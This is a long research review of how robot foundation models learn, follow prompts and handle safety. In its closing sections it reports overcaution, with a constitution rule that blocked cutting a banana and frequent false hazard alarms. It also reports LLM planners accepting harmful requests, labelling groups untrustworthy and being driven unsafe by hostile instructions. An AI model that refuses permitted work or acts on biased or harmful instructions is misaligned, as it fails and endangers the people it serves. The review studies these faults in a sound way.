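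In a *LangForce* (2026) experiment, a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. A good score on a test like this is therefore almost no evidence that a robot will follow instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies carried out the familiar task for a scene even when the instruction was empty or specified a different task.

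False cues can also come from the wording of an instruction or the usual order of actions. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that respond to a familiar noun with the action it accompanied in training, even when the verb has changed. For example, "wipe the knife" could produce the movement for "pick up the knife". The paper also describes robots that close the gripper on nothing and lift anyway, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows a grasp.

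### Controlled tests of the explanation

The spoon experiment shows that shortcuts exist but can't isolate their cause, because the pooled datasets differ in so many ways. Xing and colleagues therefore built two small datasets in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate, and each dataset paired a different range of viewpoints with a different set of starting positions for the bowl. They trained the robot on both datasets, then tested it on each set of positions from the other dataset's viewpoints.

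They tested three policies: one without language input, a small vision-language-action model, and π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model already trained on a large amount of robot data. When there was little variety within each dataset and a large gap between the two, all three policies relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the reversed tests. Widening the range of viewpoints within each dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes. Adding more bowl positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the third.

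Variety made matters worse when it was tied to the task. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, the small vision-language-action model's success in the reversed tests fell to zero. In the kitchen, a crew that moves the camera whenever it changes task would add a false cue along with the variety.

The experiments don't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose ranges of viewpoints in which behaviour would switch from one rule to the other. The choice of model also matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the viewpoint test with more policies and found that a small one, SmolVLA, did not use the shortcut, although much larger models trained on the same data did. Replacing SmolVLA's image-and-language network generally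 made it do worse. The replacement with the best general benchmark scores still produced a policy that often took the shortcut, so those scores are a poor guide when choosing a model.

Xing and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm. In the training data, one object appeared only from a left-hand camera and another only from a right-hand camera, with 20 demonstrations of each. Human raters watched every test that reversed these pairings and scored it 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

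| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with the pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each filmed by one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The two objects, plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though the first two still appeared from only one side each. If it makes up half of each dataset, the normalised mutual information between object and viewpoint falls from 1 to 0.4. Builders may therefore not need to record every task in every setting, which could save a lot of work. But the researchers ran only ten trials per condition, and some of the gain may come from the extra training data that the third object added.

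### Repairing a dataset with altered images

The generated images in the last row of the table are an example of data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing recordings. Xing and colleagues used a network to redraw scenes from another angle, so that each task appeared from both viewpoints while the recorded actions stayed the same.

They also tried swapping objects between scenes:

1. Software finds the objects in the first image of every recording and stores their outlines in a library.
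2. For each image in a recording, it erases the object named in the instruction and fills in the background.
3. It pastes a different object from the library in the same place.
4. It puts the original object back somewhere else in the scene, so the policy has to tell the two apart.

In the simulator, this reduced π0's average shortcut score from 1.0 to 0.68, and the policy still did the wrong task more often than not. On the real arm, the score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 in a test where each fruit had originally appeared with only one camera and one background. These tests measured only the shortcut, not how often the robot finished the job.

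Object swapping changes the object shown in a kitchen recording but not the movement, so pasting a knife over a spoon would teach the robot to pick up a knife as if it were a spoon. Builders should swap only objects that a person would handle in the same way.

Too many synthetic images can also make a policy worse. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that robustness did not rise steadily with the proportion of generated video. The researchers' method summarises each image as a list of numbers, finds the direction in which the images vary most, and divides the average position along that direction by the spread. They calculate this ratio for different mixtures and choose the one with the highest value before the ratio collapses. They report that success under changed conditions rose by over 54%, but their on-robot tests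 covered only picking up a toy and folding clothes. Someone building a kitchen robot would still have to compare a few mixtures using real rollouts.

Another option is to change the training method. Gerigk and colleagues add a small classifier that predicts the task from the image alone, and they train the vision part of the policy to make that prediction harder. The visual cue keeps shifting during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable cue. In their tests, this often eliminated the shortcut.

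### Toyota's test of five kinds of added data

Pooling datasets can teach a robot shortcuts, but leaving out all outside data has a drawback too. Lin, Arora and colleagues measured the benefits of co-training at Toyota Research Institute in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026). They started with 523 hours of data for their target robot, covering 403 tasks, and added five kinds of other data. They compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 real ones.

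The simulated tests covered familiar and new tasks, with and without distribution shift, which here meant changes in appearance, such as lighting, textures and camera settings. The real-world tests included instructions with new wording and objects that were missing from the robot's own data.

| Added data | Effect under shift and on new tasks | When it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text pairs, mostly about locating objects and spatial relations | Helped | Both phases |
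| Written descriptions of the robot's own movements | Helped | First phase only |
| 1,150 hours from other robots | Helped | First phase only |
| Human video, with written descriptions | Helped | Both phases |
| Human video, with movements turned into codes | Helped only when robot data was scarce | First phase only |
| The robot's own actions, turned into codes | No significant overall benefit | – |

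The fourth and fifth rows show two ways to use the same kind of data. One of the two schemes for coding robot actions worsened performance on new tasks. The researchers suspect that its very detailed codes led the model to reproduce exact movements rather than learn anything general.

The researchers compared three schedules: mixing all the data in a single phase, training on the added data first and the robot's own data second, and keeping the added data in both phases. The timing mattered because each kind of data contributes something different. Data from other robots can help the policy learn general skills early on, but in the second phase the policy has to specialise in one body. Descriptions of the robot's own recordings link words to movements, and repeating them later adds little. Image-text pairs and descriptions of human video cover objects and scenes that the robot data lacks,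 so the policy gradually loses that knowledge if they are left out of the second phase. The researchers proposed these explanations but didn't test them separately.

None of the added data significantly changed performance on familiar tasks under normal conditions. A builder who tested only in the training kitchens could easily conclude that co-training was not worth the money.

Combining all the useful kinds of data worked best. The final policy succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks and completed an average of 69.4% of the steps in the real instruction tests. After fine-tuning on three long tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, it completed 90.2% of the steps.

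These results can be consistent with those of Xing and colleagues, even though the data from other robots came from Open X-Embodiment. The Toyota researchers used a selected subset, converted it to their own robot's format, and got the largest gains when they left it out of the second phase. They also measured average success without reversing specific pairings of task and viewpoint, and pooled data can raise the average while a shortcut remains in an untested combination.

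### Losing knowledge about images and words

Robot training can erase what a vision-language-action model had learned from images and text. The longer version of *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) includes scores on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The original image-and-language model scored 31.7 out of 100. After training on the robot's data alone, it scored 0.06 and could no longer produce language. A model trained with image-text pairs in the mix scored 57.7, and the final policy scored 58.0.

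A kitchen robot that has lost this knowledge may still load plates well. The loss becomes dangerous when someone asks it to keep medicine away from the children and the pill box did not appear in any demonstration.

Scores on questions about photographs don't fully explain how well a robot performs. Adding only data from other robots left the GQA score at 0.01 but still helped the robot under shift. A model that has stopped producing sentences may still have some ability to recognise objects, which a question-and-answer test would miss.

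The proportion of added data also matters. The researchers settled on nine parts robot data to one part image-text pairs, because a larger share of image-text data made the robot worse at familiar tasks and a smaller share reduced the benefit on unfamiliar ones.

### Checks to run before training

Builders can catch many false cues with a table that counts recordings by task and setting. The kitchen plan repeats every skill and every staged hazard in all 32 kitchens, so that table has no gaps. A table of task against recording device looks much worse. The plan favours a hand-held gripper for ordinary clearing and the teleoperated robot for dangerous situations. If the builders followed this strictly, the counts (leaving out recoveries) would be those in the first two rows:

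| Recordings | Hand-held gripper | Teleoperated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clearing, original plan | 8,000 | 0 |
| Dangerous situations, original plan | 0 | 1,280 |
| Ordinary clearing, balanced plan | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Dangerous situations, balanced plan | 640 | 640 |

Under the original plan, the view from the robot's own cameras predicts danger perfectly. The policy could learn to stop whenever it has that view, which is all the time once the robot is at work, without learning to detect a child's hand. The balanced plan removes this cue but requires about 33 more hours of teleoperation for ordinary clearing, at 30 seconds per recording.

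The builders should make similar tables for lighting, camera position, operator and wording. For example, if the crew always loads dishes in the morning and pans in the evening, daylight becomes a cue. The builders should also record the same scene with different instructions, such as "clear only the plates" and "clear everything", in roughly equal numbers.

The next step is to fill the empty and nearly empty cells. New recordings are the best way to do this. Where they would cost too much, a few tasks recorded in every setting can link the rest, as the third object did. Altered images can help if the recorded movement still makes sense in them. If a public dataset shares no tasks, views or objects with the kitchen data, the builders can use it only in the first phase of training or leave it out.

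Finally, the builders should hold some combinations out of training and use them to test a pilot policy with the usual pairings reversed. If plates appear only under the ceiling light in the pilot data and pans only under the window, testers should ask for pans under the ceiling light and plates under the window, with both objects on the table each time. They should record which object the robot goes for as well as whether it succeeds, so they can tell a wrong goal from a fumble. Even if the robot makes no wrong choices in 20 reversed rollouts, its true rate of wrong choices could still be as high as about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 rollouts with no wrong choices.

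## Instructing the robot during operation

Once tests with reversed pairings show that a policy responds to its instructions, an operator can use the prompt to choose among the policy's learned behaviours. Changing a prompt takes seconds, whereas recording new demonstrations takes hours or days. But a prompt can only select behaviours that training has linked to words, labels or pictures, so most of the work must be done before deployment.

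Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 in April 2026. The model's prompt can describe how to do a task as well as what to do, so the company could train the model on many clumsy and failed attempts without making it clumsy.

### The parts of a π0.7 prompt

| Part | Source in training | Source in use |
|---|---|---|
| Task, such as "clean the kitchen" | A person's description of the recording | The user |
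| Subtask, such as "open the fridge door" | A person's description of each segment | A second model, or a person |
| Goal images, up to three | Later frames from the same recording, or generated pictures | An image generator |
| Speed | Length of the recording in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500 | A length that only 15% of the task's recordings beat |
| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
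| Mistake | A person's label for each segment | Always "false" |
| Control mode | The type of command in the recording: joint or hand | Whichever suits the task |

The company calls the speed, quality and mistake labels episode metadata. The speed label is a duration, so a smaller number is a request for faster work. In the vegetable-peeling example, 8,000 steps means 160 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 commands a second.

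The user normally supplies only the task, and a high-level policy with the same architecture as π0.7 produces one subtask at a time. A 14-billion-parameter world model, adapted from a general image generator, uses the camera images and the subtask to draw the scene as it should look when the subtask is complete. Ai and colleagues explain that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but a generated wrist-camera image can show it. The world model also learned from web images and videos of people, so it can draw results missing from the robot's own recordings.

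Each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end graphics processors. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, using the previous set. The system requests new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't.

### Why unlabelled attempts make a policy worse

Suppose the training data for a task contains recordings of different quality, q. A policy that receives the observation o but no quality label learns, roughly,

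π(a | o) = Σ_q P(q | o) π(a | o, q)

A policy trained without quality labels reproduces good and bad ways of acting in the proportions in which they occur in the data. For example, if a robot is learning to pick up a cup, 70% of the recordings might score 5 for quality and the rest 2. The operators never bump the glass next to the cup in the good recordings, but they do in a third of the poor ones. An unlabelled policy that copies this mixture perfectly will bump the glass in 10% of its attempts. A policy trained with labels can be asked for quality 5, so that it copies only the good recordings, which contain no bumps.

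The result can also be worse than any single recording, because the policy may switch between operators' techniques from one chunk to the next.

Deleting the poor recordings would avoid the problem but lose useful material, because a recording with a missed grasp may show a good recovery a few seconds later. π0.7's mistake label applies to a segment, so annotators can mark the missed grasp without marking the recovery. *RePO-VLA* (2026) labels each frame with a value from 0 to 1. Successful attempts and effective recoveries get 1, and the movements that led to an error get less, so training keeps the error separate from its correction. The early movements in a completely failed attempt still get some value.

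π0.7's training data also includes the attempts that π∗0.6 made while it practised with reinforcement learning. The general model can thereby learn to copy several specialists, and the labels let an operator ask for their best work.

### Hiding parts of the prompt during training

The developers hid parts of the prompt at random during training. They included goal images in 25% of examples, and left out the subtask text in 30% of those. They omitted all three metadata labels from 15% of examples, and each label also had a separate 5% chance of being left out. If these choices were independent, the policy received all three labels in about 73% of examples (0.85 × 0.95³). The developers always included the control mode.

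Because parts of the instruction were hidden in some training examples, an operator can leave out any of those parts. A policy trained with a goal image in every example would face a distribution shift as soon as the image generator failed.

Goal images also make training much easier. A policy that has pictures of the present and the near future only has to work out the movement between them. Ai and colleagues found that the model trained significantly faster with goal images, so they limited the use of these images. A policy that always had them would presumably get little practice at following words. They also trained the model on both real frames and generated images, because generated images contain errors that real ones don't.

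Hiding the labels makes it possible to exaggerate their effect later, through a technique called classifier-free guidance. The policy makes one prediction with the labels and one without, and the system moves further in the direction of the difference. In simplified form:

guided = with labels + β × (with labels − without labels)

Suppose the gripper would move at 10 cm per second without labels and at 12 with them. If β is 1.3, the guided speed is 12 + 1.3 × 2 = 14.6 cm per second. Ai and colleagues used values of β from 1.3 to 2.2 on difficult tasks. They applied the adjustment within each refinement pass, not to the finished movement, so the real effect doesn't follow this calculation exactly. Still, guidance can produce movements outside the range of the recordings, so the arm needs a separate speed limit.

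### Testing the quality labels

Successes per hour dropped most when Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 without metadata labels or without data from autonomous attempts. The full model matched the specialist models that the company had trained separately for laundry, espresso making and box building, and it completed more boxes and varied laundry items per hour than they did.

A second experiment separates the effect of the labels from the effect of having more data. The researchers ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and by the quality of the fold. They then trained eight models from scratch, one with labels and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without labels, adding the poorer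 recordings could make the policy worse. This is good evidence that labels help with folding, but the experiment covers only one kind of task.

An independent study found more mixed results. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) added π0.7-style quality scores to the instructions for three other models. They scored 5,000 simulated, teleoperated demonstrations by how consistently each progressed towards the goal. After pre-training, they fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 new tasks, all labelled quality 5, and asked for quality 5 in the tests. Each version made 1,200 attempts.

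| Model | Success without labels | Success with labels | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 7 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 45 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 25 |

Seven extra successes in 1,200 attempts could easily be luck. In all four matched comparisons for X-VLA, discarding the lower-scoring half of the data worked better than labelling it. Labelling whole recordings worked better than labelling short chunks in five of six comparisons.

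The conditions were too different for these results to refute the company's findings. Yan and colleagues used about 35 hours of data from human operators, and their automatic scores agreed only moderately with people's judgements. Even so, the kitchen robot's builders shouldn't assume that labelling poor data is better than deleting it. They could train one policy each way and compare the two in the kitchens they have set aside for testing.

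### Following instructions in unfamiliar rooms

The company tested how well π0.7 follows instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills. The score was the percentage of instructions the robot followed correctly. π0.7 followed a high proportion of them and did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6.

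The score measures how often the robot follows individual instructions, not how often it completes whole jobs. A robot that follows 90% of its instructions would complete a five-step sequence only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

The researchers also varied the wording of requests. All three models could respond to simple ones such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than the others on requests that required an inference, such as a request to pick up the object someone would use to eat soup. Goal images improved its results further, probably because the image generator learned from many more pictures of everyday objects than the robot data contains.

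Ai and colleagues also found goal images critical for getting the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, an instruction that contradicted the training data.

Total scores on the reversed tasks can be misleading. In the reversed-bin test, testers gave one point for each of seven dishes put in the trash and each of five pieces of trash put in the dish bin. A robot that threw everything in the trash would score seven out of 12 without distinguishing dishes from trash. In the microwave test, four of the six points were for opening and closing doors. Builders who run similar tests should record where each object ended up as well as the total score.

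The developers report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. When π0.7 used goal images to fold shirts on the unfamiliar UR5e arms, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, each making three attempts, averaged 80.6%.

Physical Intelligence ran all of these π0.7 tests and compared the model mainly with the company's earlier ones. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out that there is no common method for checking the results independently. *RoboDojo* (2026) shows what such a check could look like. It ran the older π0.5 and two other policies through the same 18 real-world tasks, on three kinds of robot, three times each. Overall scores were stable between rounds, but results for individual tasks varied more.

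### Coaching the robot through a new task

When the developers asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it a series of short instructions, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". In this method, which the company calls coaching, the person's instructions replace the high-level policy's subtasks, and the model needs no new training.

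According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), human guidance raised the robot's success rate with the air fryer from 5% to 95%. Clubic instead reports that engineers rewrote vague instructions as detailed steps until the robot succeeded, without changing the model. Both reports may describe the same thing, since dividing a task into steps is one way to reword it. Either way, a low success rate can result from a poor prompt as well as a poor policy, so testers should try several wordings before concluding that the robot lacks a skill.

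The task was not entirely new to the model. Ai and colleagues searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related recordings from the public DROID dataset. The model probably also learned about air fryers from web images and text. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset is too large for them to be certain which tasks are new to the model.

Coaching can also make the robot more independent. The developers used the coaches' instructions, without new teleoperation data, to train the high-level policy to produce the next instruction from the camera images, the task and the steps so far. On five tasks, the robot then did roughly as well on its own as with a live coach.

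This training teaches the robot the order of the steps but doesn't teach it new movements. If the dishwasher in a family's kitchen has an unusual latch, an adult could coach the robot to press the latch and then lower the door, provided it can already press and pull. The high-level policy also imitates a person, so it has the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. If the latch never jammed during coaching, the policy has no example of which instruction to give when it does.

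Coaching is too slow to keep people safe. A coach needs time to notice a problem and speak, and the delay between action chunks adds to that time. If the policy runs on a remote computer, a poor connection adds more. Anyone who coaches a robot arm therefore also needs a stop button that works without the policy.

### Remembering earlier observations

Some tasks depend on events that the cameras can no longer show. For example, a picture of a coffee grinder may not show whether the robot has added one scoop of beans or two. π0.7 therefore receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart. Its vision network compresses them so that the history takes up no more space in the model than a single frame. The history was missing from 30% of training examples, so the policy can also work without it.

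The design comes from MEM, a memory system that Physical Intelligence introduced in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes. Six frames cover only about six seconds, so the high-level policy can also use a written list of earlier subtasks, which takes up far less space than video.

Ai and colleagues tested memory with four tasks: adding exactly two scoops of beans to a grinder, placing three mugs on a coffee machine in turn, finding an object in a drawer and cleaning a window. π0.7 did as well as or better than versions of π0.6 that the company had fine-tuned for these tasks. The published scoring for the scooping task gives points for the first and second scoops but lists no deduction for a third, so a high score doesn't prove that the robot can count to two and stop.

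A memory made of past instructions can also be wrong. The entry "put the glass in the dishwasher" in the kitchen robot's list records only that the high-level policy gave the instruction, and the glass may have slipped back onto the table. The system needs to confirm from the cameras that a step succeeded before it moves on.

### Learning from an example in the prompt

A recorded demonstration can also serve as an instruction, as it does for Generalist AI's GEN-1.5. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the recording changes the robot's behaviour without changing the numbers in its network. The effect ends once the recording leaves the context. It remains uncertain how reliably GEN-1.5 follows recorded demonstrations in unfamiliar homes.

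An example can show a movement that is hard to describe, such as how to hold a dish with an awkward handle. It can also be ambiguous. If someone shows the robot how to put a red cup in the top rack of the dishwasher, the lesson could apply to that cup, to all cups or to anything red. A second example with a blue cup would rule out the last possibility, and a few words of instruction could settle the rest.

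In-context learning still depends on earlier training. The policy must have learned to use an example in its prompt, just as π0.7 had to learn what "quality 5" meant, and it must be able to make the movements the example requires.

### What a better prompt cannot fix

No wording can produce a skill the policy hasn't learned. *VG-Steer* (2026) measured this limit with a method that adjusts a policy's movements while it runs, pulling them towards target distances between points in the scene. The method adds about 12 milliseconds to a 61-millisecond prediction and works with more than one policy. But it helped most when the original policy was already fairly competent, and in real-world tests it had little effect in situations far from the training data.

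A test with π0.7 supports the same conclusion. The developers removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks, and the model became much worse at new short tasks. Removing a random 20% reduced performance far less. The model's ability to follow new instructions therefore depended on the variety of tasks in the data as well as the design of the prompt.

Companies that use these models still collect demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies fine-tune its latest models on their own data. The companies record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One company spent four days on this process to teach a robot to smooth the edges of small machine parts.

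An instruction can also be ambiguous or wrong. "Put the glasses away" could mean drinking glasses or reading glasses, and if both are on the table, the high-level policy may choose the wrong ones. π0.7 may then carry out the wrong subtask very well. Asking for quality 5 doesn't help, because the score measures how well the robot does the task, not whether the user wanted it done. If a request could damage something, the robot should name the object it is about to move and wait for confirmation.

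Goal images carry a similar risk, because the image generator can draw a convincing picture of the wrong result, such as one with a pill box in the bin along with the food packaging. A correct picture can also go out of date. The robot gets a new set of images every four seconds, and each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate, so it may be using a picture based on a scene more than five seconds old. If a child has reached across the table since then, the picture still shows a table with nobody near it. The policy also receives current camera images, but nothing guarantees that it will prioritize them over the goal.

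Finally, asking for a result with a label does not guarantee it. Physical Intelligence always prompts π0.7 for top quality and no mistakes, but the robot still sometimes fails, even at tasks it has practised. Labels are least reliable when few recordings match them. Suppose the kitchen builders have 1,600 recordings of a skill, of which 5% scored 5 for quality and 15% were as fast as requested. If speed and quality were unrelated, only 12 recordings would meet both criteria. The builders should count the matching recordings before they choose the settings, and ask for a slower speed if there are too few.

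## Supplying safety rules and information about people

A planner is a model, usually a large one trained on text and images, that takes a request and chooses the next step for a vision-language-action model to carry out. The high-level policy does this for π0.7. Because the planner works in language, an operator can add rules ("never put medicine in the bin") and facts about the household ("a four-year-old lives here") to its prompt.

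The planner produces text that its training makes likely, given everything in the prompt. A rule about medicine in the prompt therefore makes the step "put the pill box in the bin" less likely, but not impossible.

### Writing rules from pictures and injury reports

A list of such rules is sometimes called a robot constitution. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe how Google DeepMind generated constitutions automatically:

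1. Take a picture of an ordinary home or office from videos recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras.
2. Have a model propose a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and have an image generator draw it.
3. Have the model invent several situations that fit the picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. Have it write rules that would prevent the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
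5. Go through the resulting rules one by one, and keep a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict.

Step 3 is included because an instruction can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg may suit a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

The researchers also used injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, which record roughly 500,000 injuries a year. A model rewrote the reports as short scenes told by the injured person or somebody nearby, and these scenes supplied test questions. The same method can produce rules from the scenes, but the robot constitutions in the tests came only from the pictures.

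A language model then amends the rules. It invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being would forbid life-saving surgery if taken literally, so the amended law allows the robot to minimise harm instead. After about ten rounds, rules tend to become general and wordy.

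### How much the rules improve a model's judgement

An operator uses a constitution by pasting it in front of the request. In the ASIMOV benchmark, the model receives the constitution's rules, a description of the situation, often a picture, and an instruction. It then answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable.

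Sermanet and colleagues ran the test in two modes. In the second, they reversed the model's sense of good and bad but still required it to obey the constitution, to find out how much of the judgement came from the written rules. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules in the prompt | Normal mode | Reversed mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
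| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure is the 84.3% in the last row. But a family's robot should usually run in normal mode, where the rules raised agreement by only about four percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the wording of the question, because without a constitution the model had to say whether the instruction was undesirable, which the researchers acknowledge is more ambiguous. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best one's score is probably due partly to luck.

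Rules can also make a model's judgement worse. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 87.6%, while a set of six generated rules raised it to 94.7%.

The best constitution overall is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. The planner would have to process all of it, and few families would check it. The 32-rule version is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower.

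In live video trials, a model refused to let somebody cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would be a nuisance in most homes. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review and edit every constitution before use.

### From judging an action to choosing a safe one

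The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a bad instruction. A robot also has to choose a safe plan and carry it out, and it may succeed at one of these steps but fail at the next.

The leading models of September 2025 were better at naming a danger than at judging how an action would affect it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested them on ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. In one written scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in such scenes 92.3% of the time on average. When asked how a proposed action would change the risk, the best model scored 74%.

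The models did even worse when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. In a typical prompt, the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model must point to the objects the robot may lift. The best model pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 75%.

Extra reasoning before the answer generally reduced these errors. Training on 200 more examples, with the reasoning written out object by object, gave a Gemini robotics model the lowest violation rate of all. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

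Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, compared judgement and planning directly. They put hazards into 30 simulated kitchens and gave the same model two jobs. As a judge, it had to name the hazard. As a planner, it had to choose the next step in a household task and deal with any hazard first. For instance, a planner washing a butter knife should first take the phone out of the sink. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it also received an accurate written description of the scene:

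| Hazard | Named the hazard | Chose the step that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, such as an unattended stove | 100% | 100% |
| Property damage, such as a phone in the sink | 85.7% | 35.7% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 92.9% | 28.6% |
| Falls and trips | 76.5% | 11.8% |
| Average of all six types | 92.5% | 60.1% |

With images alone, the averages fell to 52.5% and 33.1%. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples, so the figures for individual hazards are rough. But the gap also appeared in the other ten models. Qwen 3 VL 32B, an open model, named 57.2% of hazards and fixed 19.7%, although it chose the expected step 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that models tend to put the task ahead of the hazard.

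The scoring was strict, because a planner had to choose one particular corrective step and state that its purpose was to remove the hazard. The test was otherwise easy, since the planner always received a correct history of earlier steps, even if its own choices would have produced a different one.

Adding a separate judge to warn the planner helped only partly. It raised Qwen's average success rate from 19.7% to 32.5%, and its success rate for misused appliances from 0.7% to 71.1%, but success for fire hazards fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. The judges also raised many false alarms, with nearly all the models reporting hazards in more than half of the safe scenes.

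Even a much lower rate of false alarms would irritate a family. If the kitchen robot's planner wrongly stops at 5% of safe objects, and each clearing involves 12 objects, the robot will stop needlessly at least once in about 46% of clearings.

### From a safe plan to a safe movement

Even if a planner chooses correctly, the result may be unsafe, because the action model can drop the phone or fall back on a habit. Physical Intelligence's reversed-bin test showed that a familiar scene can compete strongly with an instruction. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that the usual training for vision-language-action models rewards task performance but does nothing to enforce safety. If the kitchen robot's planner planned a correct fix for 60.1% of hazards and its arm carried out 90% of those plans safely, the robot would safely fix only about 54% of hazards.

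*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests robots in simulation and counts unsafe successes separately, such as when a robot puts a plate in the dishwasher but knocks over a glass on the way. Its scenes contain no people, so it can't measure whether an arm comes too close to someone.

Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing a robot's actions by examining how a planner directs other software. According to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026) objects that a good result under test conditions doesn't certify a whole robot or establish what it may do at a particular site. The objection is sound, although the paper is promoting its own certification scheme.

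Google announced the benchmark in July 2026 together with a new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), which presents the company's own results, reports that the planner beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also reports that the planner halted a humanoid robot when a person approached and resumed work once the area was clear.

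The planner still has trouble tracking progress through physical tasks. Hansen and Xu report that 57.4% of the time, it correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from, which was better than competing models. A planner that misjudges progress could send the arm back for a second plate while the first is still balanced on the dishwasher door.

### How facts about people change a plan

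Personal information can protect people. A planner given Ben's nut allergy as part of its input can avoid serving him peanuts. But language models learn from text that contains prejudices, so mentioning Ben's nationality or disability may change the plan when it shouldn't.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested this on several highly rated language models. The tasks included deciding how close to come to a person, which facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home. The researchers drew on existing planning methods such as SayCan, in which a language model estimates how much each available action would help with the task. In outline, the planner compares

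P(action | request, description of the person)

for every action on the list. If the description changes and the request stays the same, any difference in the ranking comes from the description.

The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". Nobody had written a rule telling them to do this. In a kitchen, such a label might lead a planner to refuse a mute resident who asks for a knife to cook dinner, but bring one to everyone else.

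The researchers also gave the models free-form requests, some of them dangerous, violent or unlawful. All the models failed this safety test. The requests they accepted included taking away people's mobility aids, making false statements that could cause an accident, and sexual predation. The responses were text, so they show what a planner might approve, which a robot arm might not be able to carry out. Hostile instructions have also made robots driven by language models act unsafely, including some already on sale.

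The study covers models available by mid-2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows the company's policies on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does, but that comparison does not measure whether the model treats a mute resident like everyone else. The kitchen robot's builders should therefore repeat the discrimination tests on their chosen planner, and again after every update.

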